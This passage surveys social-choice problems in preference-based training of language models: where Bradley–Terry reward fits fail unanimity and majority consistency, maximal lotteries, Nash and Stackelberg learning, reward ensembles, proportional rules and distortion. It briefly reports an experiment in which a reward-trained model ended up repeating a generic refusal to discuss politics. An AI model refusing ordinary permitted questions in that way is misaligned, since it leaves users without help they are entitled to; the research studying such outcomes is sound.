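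The word "available" matters because a linear reward may be unable to match the majorities even if they contain no cycle. Majority consistency places no requirement on the reward model in such cases. Suppose responses a, b and c are the corners of an equilateral triangle, m is its centre, and three annotators have the rankings ambc, bmac and cmab. Each annotator's direction points almost exactly at their favourite corner. The majorities agree with the ranking m, a, b, c, so m is the Condorcet winner. But a linear reward gives m the average of the three corners' rewards, so m can never come first. Ge and colleagues give a similar example with seven responses and three features.

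With free rewards, the Bradley–Terry fit always respects unanimity, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score. With shared features it may not. Suppose there are a thousand prompts, each with three responses whose features are

$$a = (2, 1), \qquad b = (1, 1), \qquad c = (0, 0).$$

Two thirds of the annotators have direction (1, 2) and rank the responses abc. The other third have direction (−1, 0) and rank them cba, so every pair splits two to one. The model could match all three splits only if the three reward gaps were equal, but the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. The best fit spaces the rewards evenly. The first feature already has evenly spaced values of 2, 1 and 0, so the fit gives it a weight of about 0.47 and gives the second feature no weight.

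We now add one more prompt with two responses, y and z. Response y is 1 lower than z on the first feature and 1 higher on the second. Annotators in the larger group value y more by −1 + 2 = 1, and those in the smaller group also value it more by 1, so everyone prefers y. But the fitted model gives y a reward 0.46 lower than z's and predicts that only 39% of annotators prefer it. To correct this, the second weight would have to exceed the first, which would worsen the predictions on the other thousand prompts. The model also fails majority consistency, because a reward with weights (1, 2) would agree with every majority.

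Ge and colleagues' own construction uses a single prompt. They start with the same a, b and c and add a near-copy of each, placing the copy of c so that everyone prefers it to c. The copies are so close to the originals that the fitted direction hardly changes, and it gives the copy of c a lower reward than c. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that four responses are enough. In these versions the error in the rewards can be tiny, because the two responses are almost identical. It can be much larger when other comparisons determine the direction, as in the example with a thousand prompts.

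The theorem covers every convex loss that never decreases as the reward gap in the wrong direction grows, including the logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model. Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure as competition among comparisons for influence over weights of limited size. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction produces a high loss, which keeps the weights from growing. Comparisons that are frequent, or whose responses differ greatly in their features, have the most influence on the fitted weights, while a unanimous comparison of an unusual kind has little.

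This failure requires unanimity, which is rare in large groups of annotators. But developers can also train on comparisons made according to written principles, as Anthropic does in its Constitutional AI method. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. With only two or three principles, unanimity is common, and a violation means that the model gives a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

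### Using only the majorities

Ge and colleagues' majority-based loss satisfies majority consistency, but no rule that relies only on the majority tournament can guarantee unanimity when rewards are linear.

The proof uses nine responses with four features. Responses a, b, c and d each have a 1 in a different feature and 0 elsewhere. Four more responses are their opposites, with −1 in place of 1. The ninth, m, has 1/5 in every feature. No direction can put m first, because m's reward is at most four fifths of the largest absolute weight, and one of the other eight responses has a reward equal to that absolute weight.

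Five annotators each rank one of a, b, c and d first, m second, then the other three, and last the four opposites in reverse order. The table gives four possible profiles, showing only how the annotators order a, b, c and d.

| Never ranked first | Orders of the five annotators |
|---|---|
| a | bacd, cabd, cbda, dabc, dabc |
| b | abcd, abcd, cbda, cbda, dabc |
| c | abcd, abcd, bcda, bcda, dabc |
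| d | abcd, abcd, bdac, bdac, cdab |

All four profiles have the same majority tournament. Response m beats every other response, each of a, b, c and d beats every opposite, and the majorities among a, b, c and d are those of the four-alternative example used for McGarvey's theorem. A rule that uses only the tournament must therefore give the same ranking for all four profiles. That ranking must put some response above m. If that response is a, the rule violates unanimity in the first profile, where all five annotators prefer m to a. The other three profiles rule out b, c and d in the same way. Ranking an opposite above m also violates unanimity, because every annotator in every profile prefers m to the opposites.

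The tournament does not distinguish a five-to-nothing vote from a three-to-two vote, so the rule cannot determine which responses it can safely rank above m. This would not matter if rewards were unconstrained, because m could be ranked first.

Kemeny's rule, which counts individual disagreements instead of majorities, doesn't solve the problem either. It normally satisfies both majority consistency and unanimity, but when restricted to rankings that a linear reward can produce, it satisfies majority consistency but not unanimity.

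### A rule that satisfies both conditions

Ge and colleagues propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. Like Copeland's rule, it counts each response's pairwise wins. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the eligible response with the most wins. A response is eligible for a place if some direction ranks it there, leaves the places already filled unchanged and agrees with every unanimous preference.

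In the first profile of the table, m has the most wins but cannot come first. Responses a and b are next, with six wins each. Since everyone prefers m to a, placing a first would violate unanimity, so b comes first.

A computer can test each placement with a linear program, which looks for weights θ that satisfy a list of inequalities such as $r_\theta(a) \ge r_\theta(b) + 1$. The number of programs grows only with the square of the number of responses. The rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. It also ranks a response first whenever most annotators do, and keeps the top response on top if an annotator moves it up.

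The rule can produce the same ranking for two groups of annotators but a different one when developers merge the groups. Ge and colleagues give an example in which a panel of five and a panel of three each produce the ranking a, b, c, d, e, f, g. In the combined panel of eight, b wins six pairwise comparisons and a wins five, so b comes first. Copeland's rule has the same flaw even when rewards are unrestricted.

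Developers would also need to know the majority preference on every pair and which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from samples, but unanimity is hard to establish that way. If 90% of the population prefers one response, five random annotators will all prefer it 59% of the time. The rule might then wrongly treat the preference as unanimous and protect it.

The rule also returns a ranking, which many directions can produce. These directions all rank the responses in the data the same way but may rank new responses differently, so developers need another way to choose among them.

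### More flexible reward models

A more flexible reward model can still fail in these ways. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the annotators linear but let the reward be a polynomial in the features. For any fixed degree $k$, they use only two features and three annotators to construct a set of $k(k+1)+2$ responses on which training violates both unanimity and majority consistency. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and for other losses that are strictly convex, differentiable, bounded below and increasing at zero.

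Two annotators care only about the first feature and the third only about the second. They disagree on every pair except one, in which one response is slightly higher on both features. The other responses lie where the best possible rewards equal minus the sum of the two features. There are enough of them that no other polynomial of degree k fits as well, so the fitted reward must be close to minus the sum. It therefore falls as either feature rises, and in the pair the annotators agree on, it gives the response they all prefer the lower reward.

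This construction needs eight responses for a quadratic and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result about unanimity for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, provided the size of the parameters is suitably limited. The number of responses grows roughly with the cube of the width. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and transformers.

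Each proof fixes the size of the model first and then chooses the responses. A network large enough to give every response in a fixed dataset its own reward would regain unanimity on those responses. The theorems therefore show that no fixed size guarantees unanimity on every dataset, but they do not show that any particular reward model violates it in practice.

### Better-balanced comparisons

In theory, changing the data works better than enlarging the model. Hollender and Kraiczy return to linear rewards and assume that the differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often and have the same length. Training then satisfies unanimity even for responses that never appeared in the data, as long as at least two annotators have different directions. The theorem again covers the Bradley–Terry loss.

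The proof uses the symmetry of the data. Among reward directions of the same length, those closer to an annotator's own direction make that annotator's share of the loss smaller. If the fitted direction opposed some change that all annotators favour, turning it towards that change would bring it closer to every annotator's direction and lower the total loss, so the original direction could not have been the best fit.

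Both assumptions about the data matter. In the example with a thousand prompts, the differences were (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1), which all point in similar directions, and nothing like (−1, 1) appeared until the extra prompt. Covering all directions is not enough if some differences are longer than others, as Hollender and Kraiczy show with lengths that follow an ellipse. (They used GPT-6 to complete the proof of this example and verified it themselves.)

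Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering all directions is harder, particularly with thousands of features, and may require new comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough. A language model's responses may also never differ in some of these directions.

Even perfectly balanced data do not guarantee majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that developers should want it here. If 51% of annotators share one direction and 49% share another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the first group completely, and to switch completely to the second if 2% of the annotators change sides. A compromise between the two directions may be more sensible.

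### Features that hide a cycle

Features also determine which responses a reward model can distinguish. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* studies models whose reward can be any function of the features, not only a weighted sum. These models must still give the same reward to responses with identical features.

Its main example has three responses, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two-to-one majorities that form a cycle. A model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third, which hides the cycle. Using both features distinguishes all three responses and reveals the cycle, but no reward can match it.

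The paper measures how far a reward model's loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor of the annotators' choices. Let p be the actual share who prefer one response to another, $\tilde p$ the average share over all pairs with the same features, and q the reward model's prediction. The excess loss is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, q)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

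where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single reward can match, and the paper proves that frequent cycles with large majorities force it up. It assumes that annotators choose with logistic noise and that reward gaps stay within certain limits.

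The paper concludes that richer features reduce the first term but can increase the second, so an intermediate level of detail may be best. The two terms can move in opposite directions, but adding features to the existing ones cannot make the best achievable total worse, because developers can ignore the additions and keep the old reward. In the example, the best fit predicts an even split on every pair whether the model uses one feature or both, so the total is the same.

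The paper's experiments use synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot answers. As the features became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. That could not happen with nested features and a perfect fit, so there must be another cause, perhaps imperfect fitting or the limits on reward gaps.

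The paper also examines whether training the features and the reward together would find the best level of detail. It models repeated rounds in which developers refit the reward and then shift the responses towards those with higher rewards. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next. The process settles only when all remaining responses have the same reward, because the shift changes the mix of responses whenever their rewards differ. This condition for settling does not apply to developers who train features and reward together once, on a fixed set of comparisons.

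## Training methods that do not force a ranking

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so developers can train it towards a probability distribution over responses instead of a single best response. Every response in a majority cycle loses to some other response, but there is always a distribution, called a *maximal lottery*, that does not lose on average to any response or any other distribution.

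### Maximal lotteries

Let $M_{ab}$ be the share of voters who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. Two players each pick an alternative without seeing the other's pick. If the first picks a and the second picks b, the first wins $M_{ab}$ from the second (or pays, if the number is negative). Both may pick at random. If the first uses probabilities p and the second uses q, the first player's average gain is

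$$p^{\top} M q = \sum_{a,b} p_a\, q_b\, M_{ab}.$$

A maximal lottery is a choice of p that makes this at least zero for every q. The game is symmetric between the players, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each can guarantee an average of at least zero. A maximal lottery therefore always exists, and a linear program can find one quickly.

For a three-cycle $a \to b \to c \to a$, it is enough to check p against opponents who always pick a, always pick b or always pick c. This gives three conditions:

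$$p_c M_{ca} \ge p_b M_{ab}, \qquad p_a M_{ab} \ge p_c M_{bc}, \qquad p_b M_{bc} \ge p_a M_{ca}.$$

The product of the three left-hand sides equals the product of the three right-hand sides, so all three conditions must be equalities. The solution is

$$p_a : p_b : p_c = M_{bc} : M_{ca} : M_{ab}.$$

Each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the symmetric cycle, all three margins equal 1/3, so each alternative has probability 1/3.

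Among Condorcet's sixty voters, A beats B by 6 votes, B beats C by 24 and C beats A by 10. The lottery's probabilities for A, B and C are therefore in the ratio 24 : 10 : 6, or 60%, 25% and 15%. Condorcet's own method and a Bradley–Terry reward model both put B first. The lottery favours A because A loses only to C, and C is a risky pick since it loses heavily to B.

If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. In the earlier example with three annotators who rank abc and two who rank bca, the lottery always picks a, and it would do the same if c were absent. Near-duplicates don't distort the result either. Adding a copy of b to the symmetric cycle leaves a and c with one third each, and b and its copy share the remaining third. The same addition moved a above c in the Bradley–Terry fit.

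However, an alternative can lose probability when a voter moves it up. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, list this failure of monotonicity among the rule's weaknesses. Suppose two of Condorcet's voters switch their ranking from B, A, C to A, B, C. A's margin over B rises from 6 to 10, and the ratio becomes 24 : 10 : 10. A's probability falls from 60% to 55%, while C's rises from 15% to 23%.

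*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* credits the maximal lotteries rule to Germain Kreweras (1965) and Peter Fishburn (1984). It also cites a 2020 proof by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that, among rules that return probabilities, only maximal lotteries satisfy versions of Arrow's main conditions.

### Nash learning and self-play

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced *Nash learning from human feedback* in 2023. Developers first train a preference model, which reads a prompt with two responses and predicts what share of people prefer the first. They then train a language model π to do as well as possible against the strongest rival π′:

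$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. In practice, both models also pay a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Without the penalty, this is the same game as before, because a win probability is one half plus half the margin, so maximising one maximises the other. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. *Jackpot!* uses the link between win probability and margin to show that Nash learning and its variants approximate maximal lotteries.

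Both players face the same problem, so one language model can play both parts. In self-play methods, the model writes several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them, and training makes the winners more likely. A response's chance of winning depends on what else the model currently writes, so it has no fixed score.

This can make training unstable. If a model in the symmetric cycle mostly writes a, then c wins most comparisons and training shifts the model towards c. Then b starts to win, and after that a. The average of all the models produced during training may approach the maximal lottery while the current model keeps cycling. Developers normally release the last model rather than an average, so researchers have looked for methods whose last model also converges. Pásztor and colleagues cite extragradient preference optimization (2025) as a method with strong guarantees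 of this kind.

### When the equilibrium is a single response

Liu and colleagues proved that when no two responses tie, a Condorcet winner is necessary and sufficient for Nash learning without the penalty to have an equilibrium in which the model always gives the same response. When such an equilibrium exists, it is the only one.

If always giving y is an equilibrium strategy, then no response beats y, because the opponent would switch to any response that did. Since there are no ties, y beats every other response and is the Condorcet winner. Conversely, a model that always gives a Condorcet winner wins more than half the time against any model that sometimes gives something else, so no other strategy can guarantee an even result.

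A cycle doesn't rule out an equilibrium that always gives the same response. In an example by Liu and colleagues, 51% of people prefer a to b, 51% prefer b to c and 54% prefer c to a. A fourth response, d, beats a with 53%, b with 52% and c with 51%. Because d beats the other three, Nash learning always gives d despite the cycle.

If there is no Condorcet winner, the model must mix at least three responses. If it mixed only two, one would beat the other, and an opponent who always gave the better one would win more than half the time. Liu and colleagues also show that the mix stays within the *top set*, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it.

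Some members of the top set may get no probability. In the four-alternative example used for McGarvey's theorem, a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. All four lie on one cycle, so the top set contains all of them. But if every majority is two to one, the equilibrium gives a, b and d a probability of one third each and c zero. Response c beats only d, and b beats both c and d, so there is never a reason to pick c.

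Liu and colleagues see mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences without any special adjustment. They expect it to be common because a small panel judging many responses rarely has a Condorcet winner. But the model mixes because of cycles in majority preferences, so disagreement alone is not enough. Kim and colleagues point out that if 51% of people prefer one of two responses and 49% prefer the other, Nash learning always gives the first. Asking more annotators would also make the mixing disappear if the population has a Condorcet winner that the small panel missed.

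### A preference model that can store a cycle

Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent cycles. One design gives each response y two numbers, $v_1(y)$ and $v_2(y)$, and compares responses with the formula

$$s(y,z) = v_1(y)\,v_2(z) - v_2(y)\,v_1(z), \qquad P(y \succ z) = \sigma(s(y,z)).$$

Swapping y and z changes only the sign of s, a property called *skew-symmetry*. The predicted shares for the two responses therefore always add up to 100%, whichever one comes first in the model's input.

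If we draw each response as an arrow from the origin, s is the product of the two lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from y to z. So y beats z when z lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from y. For the symmetric cycle, we can place a, b and c at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so that each is 120 degrees behind the one it beats. With arrows of length 0.895, s is 0.693 for every arc of the cycle, and the model predicts two thirds for each.

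The same design includes the Bradley–Terry model. If $v_1(y)$ is a reward $r(y)$ and $v_2(y)$ is always 1, then $s(y,z) = r(y) - r(z)$. Using both numbers can therefore represent all the preferences that a single reward can, as well as some that it cannot.

Two numbers per response still can't represent every set of preferences. If d beats a, b and c, all three must lie within half a turn anticlockwise from d. Their order within that half-turn is a ranking, so they cannot form a cycle. The four-response example by Liu and colleagues therefore needs two such pairs of numbers per response, with s as the sum of the results from each pair. For n responses, n/2 pairs (rounded down) are enough to reproduce any percentages strictly between 0% and 100%. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a preference model of this type. A developer can compute each response's numbers once and then compare every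 two responses with little extra computation.

A reward model that predicts that people prefer a to b and b to c must also predict that they prefer a to c. A preference model that allows cycles can predict either result, so its prediction depends more on training data that compares a with c, or responses similar to them.

### Stackelberg learning

Pásztor and colleagues replace the simultaneous game with one in which the players take turns. This is called a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's economic model of firms that move one after the other. The *Leader* gives a response, and the *Follower* sees it and tries to give one that people prefer. Since the Follower will exploit any weakness, the Leader picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest. It doesn't need to randomise, because the Follower sees its response anyway.

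With Condorcet's sixty voters, A gets 25 votes in its worst comparison, B gets 27 and C gets 18. The Leader therefore picks B, and the Follower replies with A. If the Follower then had to improve on A, it would pick C, and to improve on C it would pick B.

A Follower that always moves to the response that beats the last one helps users who can ask for another answer. Suppose a user likes *a* best in the symmetric cycle. A model that gives each response a third of the time has a 56% chance of producing *a* within two attempts and a 70% chance within three. The Follower has a 67% chance within two attempts and is certain to produce *a* within three.

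Pásztor and colleagues first used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a reward model for each quality, counting simpler and shorter answers as better, and took the majority preference of the five models on each pair of responses. With 20 responses per prompt, the majority preferences contained a cycle for 57% of prompts. Each model represents a criterion rather than a person, and five random rankings would produce more cycles, with about 79 cyclic triples per prompt on average.

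They then trained a small, 0.5-billion-parameter language model in three ways. On average over the five votes, the Leader won 73% of comparisons against the untrained model and 61% against a model trained on a reward, but only 50% against one trained by Nash learning. The Follower won 80%, 66% and 59% against the same three models, and it beat the Leader's own responses 60% of the time. The votes come from the same preference model used in training, so they measure how well each method optimised its target but not whether people would agree.

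A larger experiment evaluated an 8-billion-parameter model on an outside test, AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares answers. The test's length-controlled score corrects for GPT-4's bias towards longer answers. A second test, IFEval, checks whether answers follow precise instructions.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
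| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |
| Same starting model, trained with DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |

The Follower does best on the corrected score but worst at following instructions. DPO, which gives each response a single number, does better than both Stackelberg versions on the other two measures. The DPO model also learned from stronger models' answers and feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

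### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach keeps reward models but uses several, each with a weight. Halpern and colleagues' pairwise calibration requires that, for each pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher match the share of annotators who prefer it. Each model's ranking still has no cycles, but together the models can reproduce cyclic majorities, just as a group of people with consistent preferences can.

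Matching the shares exactly is computationally hard, but a small ensemble can come close. Suppose we pick k annotators at random and use their rankings with equal weights. If a share p of the population prefers one response, the expected squared error on that pair is p(1−p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). So some ensemble of 25 reward models has an average squared error of at most 0.01, the same as if it missed each share by about 10 percentage points. However, developers who see only pairwise votes cannot build this ensemble by copying annotators' rankings.

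Halpern and colleagues therefore build the ensemble one reward model at a time. They fit the first to the vote shares and each later one to the errors that remain, readjusting all the weights each time. They tested this on four datasets, training eight reward models for each. Ensembles of two to four usually had a smaller squared error on new prompts than the best possible single reward, and the gains tapered off at around six.

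That benchmark is easy to beat on some of the data. It scores a single reward as if it predicted that everyone agrees with the majority, which gives a squared error of (1−p)² when the majority's share is p. Two opposite reward models with equal weights would predict 50% for every pair, for an error of (p−½)². This error is lower by ¾ − p, so this useless ensemble beats the benchmark whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average majority is 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, but 76% in PersonalLLM and 84% in a set of Reddit summaries. The results on the last two datasets are therefore better evidence that the ensembles learned something, although the "annotators" in PersonalLLM are reward models.

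The method needs several annotators for each pair and a record of how they split, so developers can't keep only the majority vote. They must also decide how to use the ensemble. They could train one language model for each reward, then show users several answers, let users choose a model that suits them, or pick a model at random for each request.

Picking at random from the ensemble may not reflect people's favourites, even if the ensemble matches every pair perfectly. Condorcet's sixty voters produce the same pairwise votes as a group in which 15 rank the candidates A, B, C, 17 rank them B, C, A, 18 rank them C, A, B and 10 rank them B, A, C. But B is the favourite of 27 people in the second group and only 19 in Condorcet's. An ensemble based on either group is perfectly calibrated, so a developer cannot tell from the pairwise votes which one is right.

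### Probabilities in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues want each response to appear roughly as often as people rank it first. Pairwise votes don't determine these shares, as the last example shows, but they do limit them. Let $u_y$ be the share of people who prefer y to its strongest rival. Everyone who ranks y first is part of that share, so at most $u_y$ of the population can rank y first. The proposed rule gives each response a probability proportional to this upper limit:

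$$\pi(y) = \frac{u_y}{\sum_z u_z}.$$

In Condorcet's example, the limits are 25, 27 and 18 out of 60, which add up to 70. The table compares the result with those of the other methods and leaves out any penalty for moving away from the original model.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' first choices | 38.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 60.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
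| Stackelberg Leader | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Population-proportional rule | 35.7% | 38.6% | 25.7% |

The rule guarantees every response at least a fraction $1/\sum_z u_z$ of its first-choice share, and here that fraction is 86%. The guarantee can be much weaker with many responses. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on pairwise votes can always guarantee every response more than 2/M of its first-choice share.

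Any such guarantee conflicts with always choosing a Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, that response is the Condorcet winner, but a proportional rule must still give the other some probability. Kim and colleagues let developers compromise by giving extra weight to responses with high limits. As the extra weight grows, the rule approaches one that always picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest, as the Stackelberg Leader does.

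They tested the rule with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A randomly chosen person preferred the rule's choice to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for reward-based training and 77% for Nash learning. But the rule chose every film at least 49% as often as people ranked it first, while the other two methods never chose some films. In a second test, a language model with 3 billion parameters answered questions about favourite colours, using simulated opinions. The proportional rule won 62% of comparisons with the original model and gave each colour at least 9% of its share. DPO won 86% but gave at least one colour none of its share. Differences were smaller on ordinary prompts, where GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons and classified the answers by style or expertise.

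Near-duplicate responses can distort the probabilities this rule assigns. If C has an identical copy and people split evenly between the two, each still has a limit of 18 out of 60. Together they get a probability of 41%, up from 26% for C alone, although nobody's opinion has changed. Developers would need to group similar responses first, as the tests with colours and styles in effect did.

### How much people care

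A utilitarian would object that votes do not measure how strongly people feel. This objection applies to maximal lotteries as well as majority rule, because both depend only on how many people prefer one response to another.

Comparisons can give some information about how strong preferences are if people choose less reliably when they care less. Suppose each person gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and, when two responses differ in utility by t, chooses the better one with probability $\sigma(st)$, where s measures how reliably people choose. With s = 10, someone who sees a difference of 0.02 chooses the better response 55% of the time, while someone who sees a difference of 1 almost always does.

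Now suppose that 9% of people value b at 1 and a at 0, while the other 91% value a at 0.02 and b at 0. The larger group picks b by accident about half the time, but a still wins with 50.04% of the vote. Nash learning without a penalty therefore always outputs a, for an average utility of 0.018. Always outputting b would provide 0.09, nearly five times as much.

The *distortion* of a training method is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang used the same model of how people choose and found that Nash learning's distortion is about s/2 when s is large. They also found that no method can guarantee a lower value from comparisons alone. The example above nearly reaches this limit. Standard reward-based training and DPO have a distortion of at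 least about s, even without a penalty for moving away from the original model. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially in s or have no limit, depending on which pairs the developers compare. The survey by Halpern and colleagues also describes Nash learning's welfare guarantees as optimal.

These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that Nash learning gives higher average utility on typical prompts. With only two responses and no penalty, both methods pick the majority's choice and do equally badly. The guarantee also depends on people choosing less reliably when they care less. If everyone always chose the response they preferred, however slightly, the larger group in the example could value response a at almost nothing and still outvote the smaller one, so the distortion would have no limit.

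### Random answers and training cost

Pásztor and colleagues object to random answers where consistency and reliability matter. Someone who asks the same question twice might get conflicting recommendations, and two users who got different ones would not know why.

*Jackpot!* argues that reward training is arbitrary too, since accidents of training determine which response in a symmetric cycle the model favours. An even mix represents the disagreement more accurately. It also contains only responses from the top set, so a poor answer that loses to all of them never appears. This argument works well for stories or gift ideas, where variety is welcome, but less well for legal or medical advice, where a developer might prefer the Stackelberg Leader's answer or one response that explains the disagreement.

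Asking again can also be pointless if a model always gives the same answer. In one experiment by Pásztor and colleagues, the reward-trained model ended up repeating a generic refusal to discuss politics. With one attempt each, it won 59% of comparisons with the untrained model, mainly because its answers were short and simple, but on helpfulness it won only 32%. When each model had five attempts and only the best one counted, its overall win rate fell to 34%. The Nash-trained model's answers stayed more varied, but it too gained less from extra attempts than the untrained model did.

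A second objection is that these methods take more resources to train. A reward model can score each response separately, while a preference model has to compare responses, and some Nash methods must also sample from a mixture of the current and original models, which takes a lot of computation. Pásztor and colleagues reply that their method and most Nash methods need only two responses per prompt, while common reward-based methods either need at least as many or require extra memory for a network that estimates future rewards. By this account, training takes similar resources, though using the Follower means generating a second answer for each request. Ensembles take more, because training time grows with the number of reward models, and developers may have to train and store a language model for each. Kim and colleagues say their method takes about as much computation as standard reward-based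 training and more than DPO.

The largest language models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters. Pásztor and colleagues' training run at that size took about 1,300 GPU-hours on four processors, which a university laboratory could manage. The experiments don't show how well any of these methods would work on the much larger models that most people use.
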